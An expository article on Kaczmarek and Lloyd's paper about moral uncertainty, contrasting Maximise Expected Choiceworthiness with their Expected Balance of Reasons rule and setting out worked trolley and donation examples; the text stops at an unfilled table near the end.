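# Patrick Kaczmarek and Harry R. Lloyd on moral uncertainty, pure justifiers and agent-centred options

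## Moral uncertainty and the problem of optional acts

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral theory is correct, as distinct from being unsure of the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) illustrates it with Alice, who can spend £20 on either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the money would do and still not know whether she has to give it away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

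Seventeenth-century theologians disagreed about a version of this problem. The Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while some Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, philosophers returned to the question towards the end of the twentieth century and have given it sustained attention only since Ted Lockhart's book on it in 2000.

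In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 2025), Patrick Kaczmarek and Harry R. Lloyd ask what a morally uncertain person may do when some of the theories she takes seriously leave the choice open. They argue that the leading rule for such decisions almost always singles out one act, and they propose a replacement.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

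The leading rule is modelled on decisions under ordinary factual uncertainty. In a well-known puzzle, a hundred miners are all in one of two shafts, and you have no idea which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and if you block neither, ten are certain to die. Blocking either shaft saves 50 people in expectation, while blocking neither saves 90. Few philosophers deny that you should block neither, even though this is certain to be worse than what a fully informed person would have done.

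Now let the doubt concern morality. A person's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An act's choiceworthiness is the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. Weight each theory's figure for an act by the credence in that theory, add up the results, and the total is the act's expected choiceworthiness. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC) is the rule that an act is appropriate if and only if no alternative has a higher total. "Appropriate" is a term of art here for what a morally uncertain person may do, and an act is uniquely appropriate when it is the only appropriate one, so that she must do it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd illustrate the rule with two theories and three acts:

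| Act | Theory 1 (credence 0.5) | Theory 2 (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

B is uniquely appropriate, although the person is certain that it is not the best act. Choosing it is moral hedging, which many people find sensible. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe a doctor, Susan, with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring the woman to a welfare level of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. Splitting the drug is worth 98 if it counts fully and 49 if it counts for nothing, an average of 73.5, while each of the alternatives averages 50. Susan knows that splitting is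 slightly wrong whichever view is true, but doing anything else still looks reckless.

A general argument from analogy lies behind such cases. Expected utility theory, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts; moral uncertainty calls for the same treatment; so one should maximise expected choiceworthiness. The argument depends most on the second premise, which MacAskill and Ord defend with two examples. The first is meant to show that we can assign probabilities to moral claims even though moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths. The digits of π are necessary too, yet someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit can reasonably pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is a 7. In the second example, Sophie is wondering whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating a person is wrong but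 unsure whether chickens are persons, and she cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what personhood requires. It would be bizarre if the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, because she might then have to go to great lengths to classify her doubt before she could decide what to eat.

The analogy supports treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, whatever the right treatment is. MacAskill and Ord would accept a risk-averse variant of the rule if that were correct for factual uncertainty. The analogy also carries over the requirement to maximise from expected utility theory, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, a maximising theory seems to leave no room for an interesting notion of going beyond duty.

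Some philosophers, notably Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that moral uncertainty affects what one ought to do. Kaczmarek and Lloyd set that dispute aside and ask whether norms for the morally uncertain, if there are any, allow people to do less than the best.

### Options and supererogation

Common-sense morality sometimes permits people to do less than the best. Such a permission is called an agent-centred option (or prerogative). Seth Lazar, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, writes that he could probably do more good by retraining to save lives than by writing philosophy, but he does not think he is wrong to keep writing. Most of these options protect the agent's own interests. Lazar also counts permissions to sacrifice those interests when doing so makes things worse overall, as when a dehydrated traveller gives the last of the water to a companion who needs it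 less.

Someone who could rely on such a permission but does the better thing anyway acts supererogatorily. A supererogatory act is permissible, not required, and morally better than another permissible act. The modern debate began with J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes", whose standard example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. Urmson argued that philosophers who sorted acts into the obligatory, the forbidden and the indifferent could not classify the soldier's act. The category of supererogation remains contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) sets out the so-called paradox. If an act is the best one available, the reasons for it seem conclusive, so it is hard to see how anyone could be free not to do it.

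Kaczmarek and Lloyd base their problem on a case they call Self Sacrifice. A runaway trolley is heading for five strangers who cannot escape. You can stop it by putting your legs in its path, but you will lose your legs. You are confident in a version of common-sense morality on which this sacrifice is admirable but not required. You also have some credence in a demanding theory on which it would be seriously wrong to let the five die. What is it appropriate for you to do?

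### What MEC implies in Self Sacrifice

On the demanding theory, rescue is far more choiceworthy than refusal. The overall verdict then depends on how choiceworthy each act is on the common-sense view, and the label "optional" does not settle that. Rescue might be more choiceworthy on that view too, since on some accounts of supererogation, including one defended by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, the heroic act is supported by stronger reasons. But choiceworthiness covers all of a person's reasons, including the strong prudential reasons for keeping one's legs, so refusal might be more choiceworthy, or the two acts might be equally so.

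Suppose you have 90% credence in common sense and 10% in the demanding theory, which puts rescue 4.5 units ahead. The demanding theory then adds 0.45 units to rescue's expected lead, whatever common sense contributes.

| Scores on the common-sense view | Expected lead of rescue over refusal | Appropriate under MEC |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue ahead by 1 | 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 | Rescue only |
| Level | 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 | Rescue only |
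| Refusal ahead by 0.2 | −0.18 + 0.45 = 0.27 | Rescue only |
| Refusal ahead by 0.5 | −0.45 + 0.45 = 0 | Both |
| Refusal ahead by 1 | −0.9 + 0.45 = −0.45 | Refusal only |

You are free to choose in only one of the five rows, and only because the figure of 0.5 was picked to produce a tie. If refusal stays 0.5 ahead on the common-sense view, lowering your credence in the demanding theory from 10% to 9% makes refusal uniquely appropriate, while raising it to 11% makes rescue uniquely appropriate. A change in credence too small for most people to notice in themselves would therefore take you from having to keep your legs to having to give them up.

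If someone is certain of common sense and it scores rescue higher than refusal, MEC implies that she must rescue the five, although she is certain that she doesn't have to. Sung, in *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness*, treats this as a reason not to score supererogatory acts higher. If refusal scores higher, MEC implies that she must refuse, although she is certain that rescue is permissible and admirable. MEC matches the common-sense verdict only if the two acts score equally, and its defenders do favour equal scores on most accounts of supererogation. But equal scores leave the verdict sensitive to even slight doubt. With 99% credence in common sense and 1% in the demanding theory, rescue scores 0.045 higher in expectation and is already the only appropriate act. With a one-in-a-million credence in the demanding theory, the difference is tiny but rescue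 is still the only appropriate act, unless some other theory favours refusal.

Sung independently reached much the same problem through a case in which you can save two people from a burning building only by dying yourself. If only moral reasons count, a small credence in act utilitarianism is enough to make the sacrifice obligatory. If prudential reasons also count, they will be either weighty enough to make the sacrifice inappropriate or too light to stop it from being obligatory. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, also object that the dominant views are overly demanding and incompatible with supererogation. So the problem doesn't depend on the details of trolley cases or on Kaczmarek and Lloyd's intuitions about them.

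The two acts might also be "on a par", a relation defended by the philosopher Ruth Chang in which neither act is better, yet they are not exactly equal. Assigning each act a single number cannot represent this relation, so MEC in its standard form would not apply, and it would give no answer rather than a wrong one.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd therefore object to the rule as a whole. Under MEC, a person has latitude only by coincidence, because unless two or more acts tie for the highest expected choiceworthiness, exactly one is appropriate, however confident she is in theories that grant her a choice. "Coincidence" is perhaps a little strong, since a tie is no accident when every theory she takes seriously ranks two acts equally, as with identical tins of soup. But nobody needs a prerogative to choose between tins of soup. Prerogatives matter when theories disagree and something serious is at stake,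 and in those cases a tie is a coincidence. Even a tie would not capture the common-sense view that rescue is the better of two permissible acts, because MEC ranks acts with equal totals equally.

### Why the latitude matters

A defender of MEC could reply that an uncertain person has no special claim to freedom to choose between acts, and that she should do whichever act has the highest expected choiceworthiness. Whether this reply is acceptable depends on why moral options matter.

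Lazar distinguishes several kinds of answer. Some philosophers say that a life of constant maximising would leave no room for personal projects or integrity. Others say that human beings cannot be motivated so impartially, and that morality must allow for this. Lazar thinks neither answer covers enough cases. Volunteering one evening every week or two would not destroy anyone's integrity, and most people could easily do it, yet many regard it as optional.

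Lazar's own argument starts from moral status. Suppose I had to bear a cost of X units of well-being whenever doing so would bring someone else X + 1. I would then matter only as a site "for the realisation of value". Lazar argues that persons matter unconditionally, so no one can have a duty to make every such trade. The same reasoning supports the freedom to sacrifice one's own interests. If I had to promote my own good whenever that was best, my standing would again depend on how much well-being was at stake. But other people matter too, so Lazar accepts that one must sometimes bear a reasonable cost for their sake.

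An older source of the idea is Kamm's (1992) *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself*, which connects options with the claim that each person is an end in herself, whose life has a point whether or not it helps bring about the best outcome. Christian Barry and Patrick Tomlin apply the idea to moral uncertainty. They suggest that if a person loses nearly all her latitude whenever she is unsure which theory is true, as she nearly always will be, this arguably diminishes her status as a moral agent.

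This account of options also shows why prudential reasons cannot rescue MEC simply by outweighing the moral ones. In Self Sacrifice, MEC would then require you to keep your legs. According to common sense, you may either keep them or give them up, so a requirement to keep them conflicts with this view as badly as the opposite requirement would.

Someone could accept that people have moral options but deny that a rule for the morally uncertain should preserve them. Kaczmarek and Lloyd's argument doesn't assume that options are real. They ask that a rule respond to how much credence a person gives to theories on which options are real and important. If that credence is high, the rule should be able to count some acts as better than others without making them obligatory, but if it is low or zero, the rule can legitimately pick out a single act. MEC cannot respond in this way. Kaczmarek and Lloyd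 attribute this to its use of one number for each act, since the power of reasons to make an act obligatory may differ from their power to make it permissible.

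## The proposal: weighing what reasons require and what they permit

Suppose you can spend some money on a restaurant meal or give it to a charity that would feed five hungry children. Many people think you may go to the restaurant because you would enjoy it. Now suppose the charity could feed only one child. The reason for giving is much weaker, yet you still don't have to eat out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* uses this example to show that your enjoyment has much more power to make the meal permissible than to make it required. A single number for the strength of the reason cannot represent both powers. If the number is high enough to match the claims of five children, it outweighs the claim of one, and you would have to go to the restaurant.

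Many philosophers therefore distinguish two kinds of strength that the reasons for an act can have. Their requiring strength is how far they count towards the act being required, and their justifying strength is how far they count towards it being permissible. A pure justifier is a reason with justifying strength but no requiring strength.

### Two dimensions of strength

The distinction comes from Joshua Gert, who was writing about rationality rather than morality. Gert (2003), in *Requiring and justifying*, argued that theories that give each reason a single strength value lead to intransitive or counterintuitive claims about which reasons are roughly equal. According to Christian Miller's review of Gert's book *Brute Rationality* (2004), its essential point is that a justification for an action, however strong, is never enough by itself to make the action required. Gert's examples are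 sacrifices for the sake of others. The good they do can make it rational to accept a serious injury, but declining is not irrational. Altruistic reasons have the justifying role in these cases, while prudential reasons have the requiring role. In morality the roles are usually reversed, since other people's needs can require you to act and your own interests can justify you in not doing so.

Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, supports the moral version of the distinction with three trolley cases. In the first, I can save ten people only by diverting a trolley towards two others, and I may do it. In the second, one trolley is heading for ten people and another for my son, I can stop only one of them, and I may save my son. In the third, I can save my son only by diverting a trolley towards two people, and I may not. On a single scale these verdicts go round in a circle. Saving ten matters at least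 as much as not killing two, which matters more than saving my son, which matters at least as much as saving ten. With two scales the verdicts line up as follows:

justifying strength of saving ten ≥ requiring strength of not killing two > justifying strength of saving my son ≥ requiring strength of saving ten

Values of 10, 8, 6 and 4 would work. The circle disappears as long as saving ten people has more justifying strength than requiring strength. Someone could also avoid the circle by treating all three choices as very finely balanced, but Lazar finds this implausible because the verdicts would stay the same even if the numbers changed quite a lot.

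Kaczmarek and Lloyd use the two strengths to state when an act is permissible and when it is required:

- An act is permissible if and only if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative.
- An act is required if and only if its requiring strength is greater than the justifying strength of every alternative.

They add that justifying strength is never lower than requiring strength, since whatever is required must also be permitted. The act with the most requiring strength is therefore always permissible, so a person always has something she may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already discusses the condition for permissibility under the name Pluralist Pairwise Permissibility, and Kaczmarek and Lloyd's contribution is to extend it to moral uncertainty.

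Selim Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, argues that the distinction between a reason's requiring strength and its permitting strength is "not in good standing". Kaczmarek and Lloyd define both strengths by the overall status towards which a reason pushes an act, and Berker denies that a reason's weight can be defined this way. He also argues that existing proposals for combining the two strengths lead to wildly implausible verdicts about particular cases. If the distinction turned out to be incoherent, Kaczmarek and Lloyd's proposal would have no basis. If it is merely unsupported, the damage is smaller, because a morally uncertain person can have some credence in a false theory.

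### Rights against oneself

Kaczmarek and Lloyd illustrate their rule with Daniel Muñoz's moral theory, which contains pure justifiers. In *From Rights to Prerogatives*, Muñoz begins with two common beliefs, that I may not throw you in front of a trolley to save five people and that you don't have to throw yourself. Your right against me explains why I may not harm you. Muñoz thinks it would be bizarre if your freedom not to harm yourself had nothing to do with this right, so he proposes that you hold the same right against yourself. He finds support in how people justify refusing to make sacrifices. If someone demanded your spare kidney, you might answer "But it's mine", much as you would answer "But it's theirs" if someone demanded that you steal a stranger's. You wouldn't be claiming in either case that the kidney does more good where it is.

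This proposal might imply that too many acts are wrong. Other people's rights make it wrong to harm them without their consent. If your right against yourself worked the same way, it would be wrong to make a sacrifice whenever you were unwilling to make it. But the sacrifice is supposed to be optional whatever you choose. Muñoz finds this flaw in an earlier argument that Shelly Kagan discussed.

Muñoz's solution depends on your consenting to whatever you decide to do. If you decide to put your legs in front of the trolley, you waive your right against doing so, so you can never intentionally violate that right. Muñoz argues that a consideration that lapses whenever you act against it cannot be a reason for acting otherwise. He compares it to a bomb behind a door. If the bomb switches itself off whenever you come near, you can ignore it when deciding whether to go in. In the same way, your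 right does not count towards a requirement to keep your legs.

The right can still help to make a refusal permissible, because defending an act differs from deliberating about it. While you are deliberating, you cannot assume that you will keep your legs, since that is what you are deciding. Once other people demand that you explain your refusal, you can assume that you will keep them, and you have not waived the right. You can then say that it is your body and that you are unwilling to harm it. On Muñoz's view, this reply is stronger than the excuse that everyone is biased towards themselves. It justifies the refusal, which makes the right a pure justifier.

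Muñoz discusses two serious objections. The first is that if an unwaived right counts in your defence, perhaps the harmless bomb should count too. He answers that a right matters in itself, while a bomb matters only because of what it might do, and this one will do nothing. Consequentialists, who think that only outcomes matter, cannot give this answer. The second objection is that you might be required to waive your right whenever waiving it would do the most good. To block this, Muñoz supposes that you also have a right against yourself not to lose the first right, another right protecting that one, and so on without end. He admits that this sounds "a bit extravagant" and that one can reasonably resist the whole view.

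Kaczmarek and Lloyd use Muñoz's theory as an example and do not defend it. They say only that it is coherent and that a reasonable person might have some credence in it. Several other theories have the same structure, and even Muñoz's does not depend on where prerogatives come from. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz describes them simply as considerations that justify acts without requiring or favouring them. An act is obligatory if and only if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative. Someone who cannot believe that we have rights against ourselves can therefore accept this structure and explain it another way.

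### Putting numbers on Self Sacrifice

Kaczmarek and Lloyd measure the strength of your prerogative in Self Sacrifice by asking how many people would have to be on the track before you were obliged to give up your legs. They suppose the answer is ten, which they consider conservative, and count each life as one unit. Refusing then has a justifying strength of 10. It also has a requiring strength of 1/2, because you have a prudential reason not to let a trolley crush your legs.

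Kaczmarek and Lloyd use Peter Singer's utilitarianism as the demanding theory, on which an act is permissible only if no alternative has more reason in its favour. On such a theory, a reason's requiring strength and justifying strength never differ.

| Act | Muñoz: requiring | Muñoz: justifying | Singer: requiring | Singer: justifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1/2 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rescue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

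On Muñoz's theory you may refuse, because the justifying strength of refusing (10) is greater than the requiring strength of rescuing (5). You may also rescue, because the justifying strength of rescuing (5) is greater than the requiring strength of refusing (1/2). Rescuing is supererogatory because it has more requiring strength than refusing, which is also permissible. On Singer's theory the justifying strength of refusing is only 1/2, so you must rescue.

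The numbers don't fit the description perfectly. With exactly ten people on the track, the two strengths are equal and refusing is still permissible, so the obligation begins with the eleventh person. The requiring strength of 1/2 causes a bigger problem. Kaczmarek and Lloyd say that, on Muñoz's view, you may give up your legs even to save someone else's finger, which would be foolish but not wrong. But if saving a finger counts for less than half a life, their condition makes this sacrifice impermissible. They could reduce the 1/2 to zero in Muñoz's theory, or suppose that your consent adds justifying strength to the sacrifice. Neither change would affect whether you may refuse to save the five.

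### Expected Balance of Reasons

Lazar had already combined the two strengths with probabilities to deal with uncertainty about facts. He keeps the probability-weighting of standard decision theory but drops its requirement to maximise. On one rule he proposes, an act is permissible if there are no requiring reasons against it, or if the requiring and justifying reasons in its favour together outweigh the requiring reasons against it, with all reasons weighted by probability.

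Kaczmarek and Lloyd do something similar for uncertainty about moral theories. Their rule, Expected Balance of Reasons (EBR), averages each strength across theories, weighted by credence, and then applies the same conditions as before:

- An act is appropriate if and only if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative.
- An act is uniquely appropriate if and only if its expected requiring strength is greater than the expected justifying strength of every alternative.

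For anyone who accepts Lazar's treatment of factual uncertainty, the argument from analogy behind MEC now supports EBR.

Suppose you divide your credence equally between Muñoz's theory and Singer's, and the strengths of reasons in both theories are on a common scale. Refusing has an expected justifying strength of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.25, which exceeds the expected requiring strength of rescuing, 5, so you may refuse. You may also rescue, because rescuing has an expected justifying strength of 5 and refusing has an expected requiring strength of 0.5.

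With eight people on the track, rescuing has a strength of 8 on both theories, while the expected justifying strength of refusing is still 5.25, so rescue is now uniquely appropriate. This depends on how important the prerogative is. If Muñoz's theory obliged you to give up your legs only when at least a hundred people were in danger, refusing would have a justifying strength of 100 on that theory and 50.25 in expectation, so you could refuse to save the eight.

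Kaczmarek and Lloyd don't give a general threshold, but one follows from their numbers. Let p be your credence in a theory with a prerogative of strength J, let the rest of your credence go to Singer's theory, and let n be the number of people at risk. Refusing is appropriate if and only if

pJ + (1 − p)/2 ≥ n

which is the same as p ≥ (n − 1/2)/(J − 1/2) when J is greater than 1/2.

| People at risk (n) | Strength of prerogative (J) | Appropriate at 50–50 | Lowest credence p at which you may refuse |
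|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Both | about 0.47 |
| 8 | 10 | Rescue only | about 0.79 |
| 5 | 100 | Both | about 0.045 |
| 8 | 100 | Both | about 0.075 |

MEC leaves you free to do either act only at an exact tie. With five people at risk and a prerogative of strength 10, EBR leaves you free at any credence from about 0.47 to 1. At 90%, the expected justifying strength of refusing is 9.05, far above the 5 it has to match, so moving to 89% or 91% doesn't change what you may do. EBR still has a cut-off, so if your credence is very close to 0.47, a slight change in it can remove your freedom to refuse.

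The more secure the permission is, the more doubt it can survive. With ten people at risk and a prerogative of strength J = 10, the formula gives a threshold of 1. Muñoz's theory only just allows you to refuse in that case, and the slightest credence in Singer's theory makes rescue uniquely appropriate. But if J is 100 and five people are at risk, you may let them die even though you are 95% confident that doing so is seriously wrong. Kaczmarek and Lloyd welcome the general pattern because they think stronger prerogatives should withstand more moral uncertainty. However, the result depends heavily on J. Raising J from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold for five people roughly tenfold, and there is no precise common-sense figure for how many lives would oblige someone to give up her legs.

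### Agreement with MEC, and acts that are certainly permissible

Suppose you have credence only in theories like Singer's, on which requiring and justifying strength are always equal. Each theory then assigns an act a single number, its choiceworthiness, and the act's expected requiring and justifying strengths both equal its expected choiceworthiness. Under EBR, an act is therefore appropriate if and only if no alternative has higher expected choiceworthiness, which is also MEC's condition. For this reason, Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe EBR as a generalisation of MEC.

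When the two strengths differ, Kaczmarek and Lloyd hold that MEC does not apply, because no single number represents the strength of the reasons for an act. This objection is separate from their opening one, that MEC gives the wrong answer in Self Sacrifice. A defender of MEC can either insist on one number per act and accept the loss of latitude, or avoid that loss by admitting two numbers, which requires a new rule.

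EBR also respects certainty about what is permissible. Suppose you are certain that an act A is permissible. Then:

1. On every theory in which you have credence, A's justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of any alternative B.
2. Multiplying each of these inequalities by your credence in the theory and adding them up shows that A's expected justifying strength is at least as great as B's expected requiring strength, so A is appropriate.

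The same reasoning shows that if you are certain an act is required, it is the only appropriate option. Self Sacrifice showed that MEC gives no such guarantee for permissible acts.

### Super-appropriate acts

Because EBR separates the two strengths, it can also rank one appropriate act above another. Kaczmarek and Lloyd call an act super-appropriate if it is appropriate and has greater expected requiring strength than another appropriate act. In the 50–50 case with five people at risk, rescuing has an expected requiring strength of 5 and refusing has 1/2, so rescuing is super-appropriate. Super-appropriateness is the counterpart of supererogation for a morally uncertain person, who may refuse but would do better to rescue.

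The definition assumes that more requiring strength makes an act better, which is open to dispute. A ranking by justifying strength, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as a rival proposal, would put refusing ahead by 5.25 to 5. The encyclopedia also reports Matt Bedke and Justin Snedegar's objection that philosophers define the two strengths by their roles in making acts permissible or required, which does not imply that either strength makes one permissible act better than another. Many philosophers who accept the two strengths therefore add a third quantity, such as how far a reason commends an act. If they are right, Kaczmarek and Lloyd would have to define super-appropriateness by the expected value of this third quantity, but EBR's verdicts on which acts are appropriate would stay the same.

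## Rival rules, from maximising to discretion

Defenders of MEC have two answers to the complaint that it asks too much. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss the complaint using Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give away a large share of their income. Many people reject this argument, but they should still have some credence in its conclusion, and everyone agrees that giving is permissible. Keeping the money therefore seems to carry a moral risk that giving does not, so MEC seems to require people to give even if they only slightly doubt that they may keep the money.

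### Counting demandingness twice

MacAskill and his co-authors first answer that critics count demandingness twice. If a theory asks too much, you should have less credence in it, and MEC already weights the theory by that lower credence. Rejecting MEC for the same reason gives demandingness too much weight. They compare this to arguing that eating meat isn't wrong, so MEC should be rejected because it sometimes tells people to avoid meat.

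Sung replies that there are two separate intuitions, one about what morality requires and one about what a person who is unsure about morality must do. Someone could therefore give less credence to moral theories that demand the impossible, and also reject a rule for the morally uncertain that demands the impossible, without counting the same intuition twice.

Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, answer the charge with a story about a student prize. One professor nominates A. Another wants A, B and C to share the prize for their group work, and would rather give no prize than give it to only one of them. If each professor can submit only a list of names, A is on both lists and seems the obvious winner, despite the second professor's objection. In the same way, a theory may permit an act and still count heavily against your having to do it. A rule based only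 on how each theory rates each act leaves this out.

Lowering your credence in a demanding theory doesn't always make MEC less demanding, which weakens the double-counting charge. When the two acts in Self Sacrifice score equally under common sense, MEC's verdict stays the same unless your credence in the demanding theory falls to zero.

### Adding self-interest

The second answer is that choiceworthiness should cover all of a person's reasons, including self-interested ones. If Singer is wrong, you may have more reason overall to spend the money on yourself, so giving also carries a risk.

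MacAskill and colleagues roughly estimate how the two risks compare. Saving a child's life costs about $3,200. It would be wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save that sum, and they think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. This suggests that the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so a 10% credence in his view is enough to make keeping the money inappropriate. They are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance, so keeping the money might be appropriate for someone whose credence is below 1%.

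This shows that MEC doesn't always follow the most demanding theory, but it still doesn't leave you free to choose, as Sung's dilemma about the burning building showed.

Sung adds a case about suberogatory acts, which are permissible but morally worse than another permissible act. Your sibling is dying of kidney failure, and only you have a compatible kidney. You are almost certain that you may refuse to donate, although donating would be better. If self-interest has enough weight to stop MEC from requiring you to donate, MEC requires you to refuse and let your sibling die.

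A defender of MEC could say that "required" here means rationally required, so donating the kidney would be irrational but not immoral. Sung objects that MacAskill and his co-authors define what is appropriate by what a rational and *morally conscientious* person would do. On that definition, someone who donates a kidney against her own interests must be either irrational or not morally conscientious, and neither seems true.

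Kaczmarek and Lloyd think that common sense permits people to put themselves first but doesn't require it, and that MEC's defenders mistake this permission for a requirement.

MacAskill and colleagues concede that someone who thinks a supererogatory act has stronger reasons behind it than its permissible alternative might want a separate theory of what morally uncertain people are permitted to do. They don't find that view very plausible and don't try to develop such a theory, but EBR could serve as one.

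### The television and the donation

Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, argues for demanding conclusions without relying on the whole of MEC. Suppose you can spend $500 on a new television or donate it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. You are sure that donating is either obligatory, which would make buying the television wrong, or supererogatory, which would make buying it merely permissible. If donating is obligatory, you have more reason to donate than to buy. If it is supererogatory, you have at least as much reason to donate. Donating is therefore never worse and possibly better, so Tarsney concludes that you are rationally required to donate. This dominance argument doesn't depend on how likely the demanding theory is.

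It does depend on several conditions:

- Every theory you take seriously must imply that you have at least as much reason, all things considered, to donate. The argument fails if you have any credence in a theory on which the television has more reason in its favour, or on which the two acts are incomparable or on a par.
- You must have less than 50% credence in views on which people may rationally act against the balance of their reasons. Otherwise you should think the dominance principle is probably false. Tarsney would drop this condition if the principle binds people whatever they believe.

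Tarsney thinks ordinary giving satisfies the first condition. People admire someone who gives away 5% of her pay and don't think her foolish. They feel differently about Ned Flanders of *The Simpsons*, who gives his best suit to a stranger. Tarsney therefore asks people to give until they are no longer sure that giving more would be for the best, which is much less than Singer asks. He also applies the argument to where money should go. A billionaire who gives $1,000,000 a year to an art museum would be rationally required to fund a life-saving health programme instead.

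Tarsney admits that certainty is a demanding condition, since even a slight credence in egoism could block his argument. He suggests that dominance may be a limiting case of a more general principle, such as maximising expected value. If so, the disputes about MEC would also apply to his argument.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd challenge the claim that donating must be at least as choiceworthy as buying the television. This may be true of requiring strength, but the permissive theory may also give you a strong justifying reason to buy the television. Suppose donating has a requiring strength of 5 and a justifying strength of 5 on both theories. Buying has a requiring strength of 1 on both, but its justifying strength is 8 on the permissive theory and 1 on the demanding one. If you have 80% credence in the permissive theory, buying has an expected justifying strength of 6.6, so you may buy the television,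 although donating is super-appropriate. At 50% credence, it falls to 4.5, and you must donate.

Tarsney anticipates part of this reply, since he lists the distinction between justifying and requiring strength among the accounts of supererogation that his argument can accept. But he means a view on which the reasons for donating are stronger overall and merely lack the power to require it. On Kaczmarek and Lloyd's view, donating has more requiring strength behind it and buying may have more justifying strength, so there may be no single answer to which act has more reason in its favour. Tarsney regards it as a basic conceptual truth that a person is rationally required to do what she has most subjective reason to do, that is, most reason given her beliefs. To use this principle against Kaczmarek and Lloyd, he would have to show that only requiring strength counts towards how much reason she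 has.

He also warns against building a disputed moral view into the rule for handling moral disputes. EBR largely avoids this, because it protects the purchase only if you have enough credence in a theory that protects it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd's reply is less obviously effective in the museum case. The billionaire gives up the same amount either way, so a prerogative to protect her own interests would not favour the museum. A theory that permits the museum donation would need some other justifying reason, perhaps based on her ownership of the money.

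### Two ways of using the same numbers

Someone who accepts both kinds of strength could still reject EBR. Kaczmarek and Lloyd construct two alternative rules to see whether either makes better use of the same information.

Maximise Expected Requiring Strength is the closer of the two to MEC. It permits only the act with the highest expected requiring strength, so in Self Sacrifice you must rescue the five, which has an expected requiring strength of 5, against 1/2 for the alternative. Any act it permits is also appropriate under EBR, but it requires what EBR only recommends as better. Its attraction is that it never permits an act that the requiring reasons favour less than another.

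However, suppose you have credence in only two theories, and both imply that A is supererogatory and B is permissible. You are then certain that you may do B, but the rule forbids it because A has more requiring strength on both theories. Kaczmarek and Lloyd also point out that justifying strength helps determine what each theory permits, so it would be odd if it made no difference once you were unsure which theory was true.

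The other alternative is to Minimise Expected Wrongfulness. A permissible act has zero wrongfulness. For an impermissible act, wrongfulness is the amount by which its justifying strength falls short of the highest requiring strength among the alternatives. In Self Sacrifice, with credence split equally between Muñoz's theory and Singer's, refusing has a wrongfulness of 0 on Muñoz's theory and 5 − 1/2 = 4.5 on Singer's, so its expected wrongfulness is 2.25. Rescuing has an expected wrongfulness of 0, so it is the only appropriate act.

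This rule never forbids an act that you are certain is permissible, and it suits someone whose main concern is to avoid doing wrong. Kaczmarek and Lloyd's objection is that it ignores everything else. They imagine a person with 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2:

| Act | T1: requiring | T1: justifying | T2: requiring | T2: justifying | Expected requiring | Expected justifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
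| A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 15.5 |

Both acts are permissible on T1, but only B is permissible on T2. A therefore has an expected wrongfulness of 0.5 and B has 0, so only B is appropriate. A person would have to give up an act that may be far better, because it may also be slightly wrong. EBR permits both acts and makes A super-appropriate.

A defender of the rule could reply that a conscientious person has good reason to choose B, because B is certain to be permissible and A is not. That explains why she may choose B, but it is harder to see why she must. Under EBR, B is only just appropriate, by 15.5 to 15. A slightly stronger requiring reason for A could have made B inappropriate, on any theory where B's justifying strength did not also rise.

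But then B would no longer be permissible on both theories, so EBR would not forbid anything the person knew to be permissible.

Barry and Tomlin had already stated a very similar rule, which they call Minimising Expected Impermissibility, and rejected it as too demanding. In their main example, Sue receives $30,000. She has 99% credence that she may do what she likes with it and 1% credence in Singer's view that she must give it all away, and she thinks that keeping it would be only a minor wrong even on Singer's view. The rule requires her to give all of it away, because that is the only choice she is certain is permissible.

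Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose evaluating whole sets of permitted acts. Each theory scores a set by the average wrongfulness of its acts, and can also lower the score if the set leaves the agent too little choice. Suppose an agent has 40% credence in a consequentialist theory that permits only A, and scores B at −1 and C at −20. The agent has 60% credence in a second theory, which permits all three acts and on which having a choice among them is valuable.

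| Acts permitted | Consequentialist theory (0.4) | Permissive theory (0.6) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
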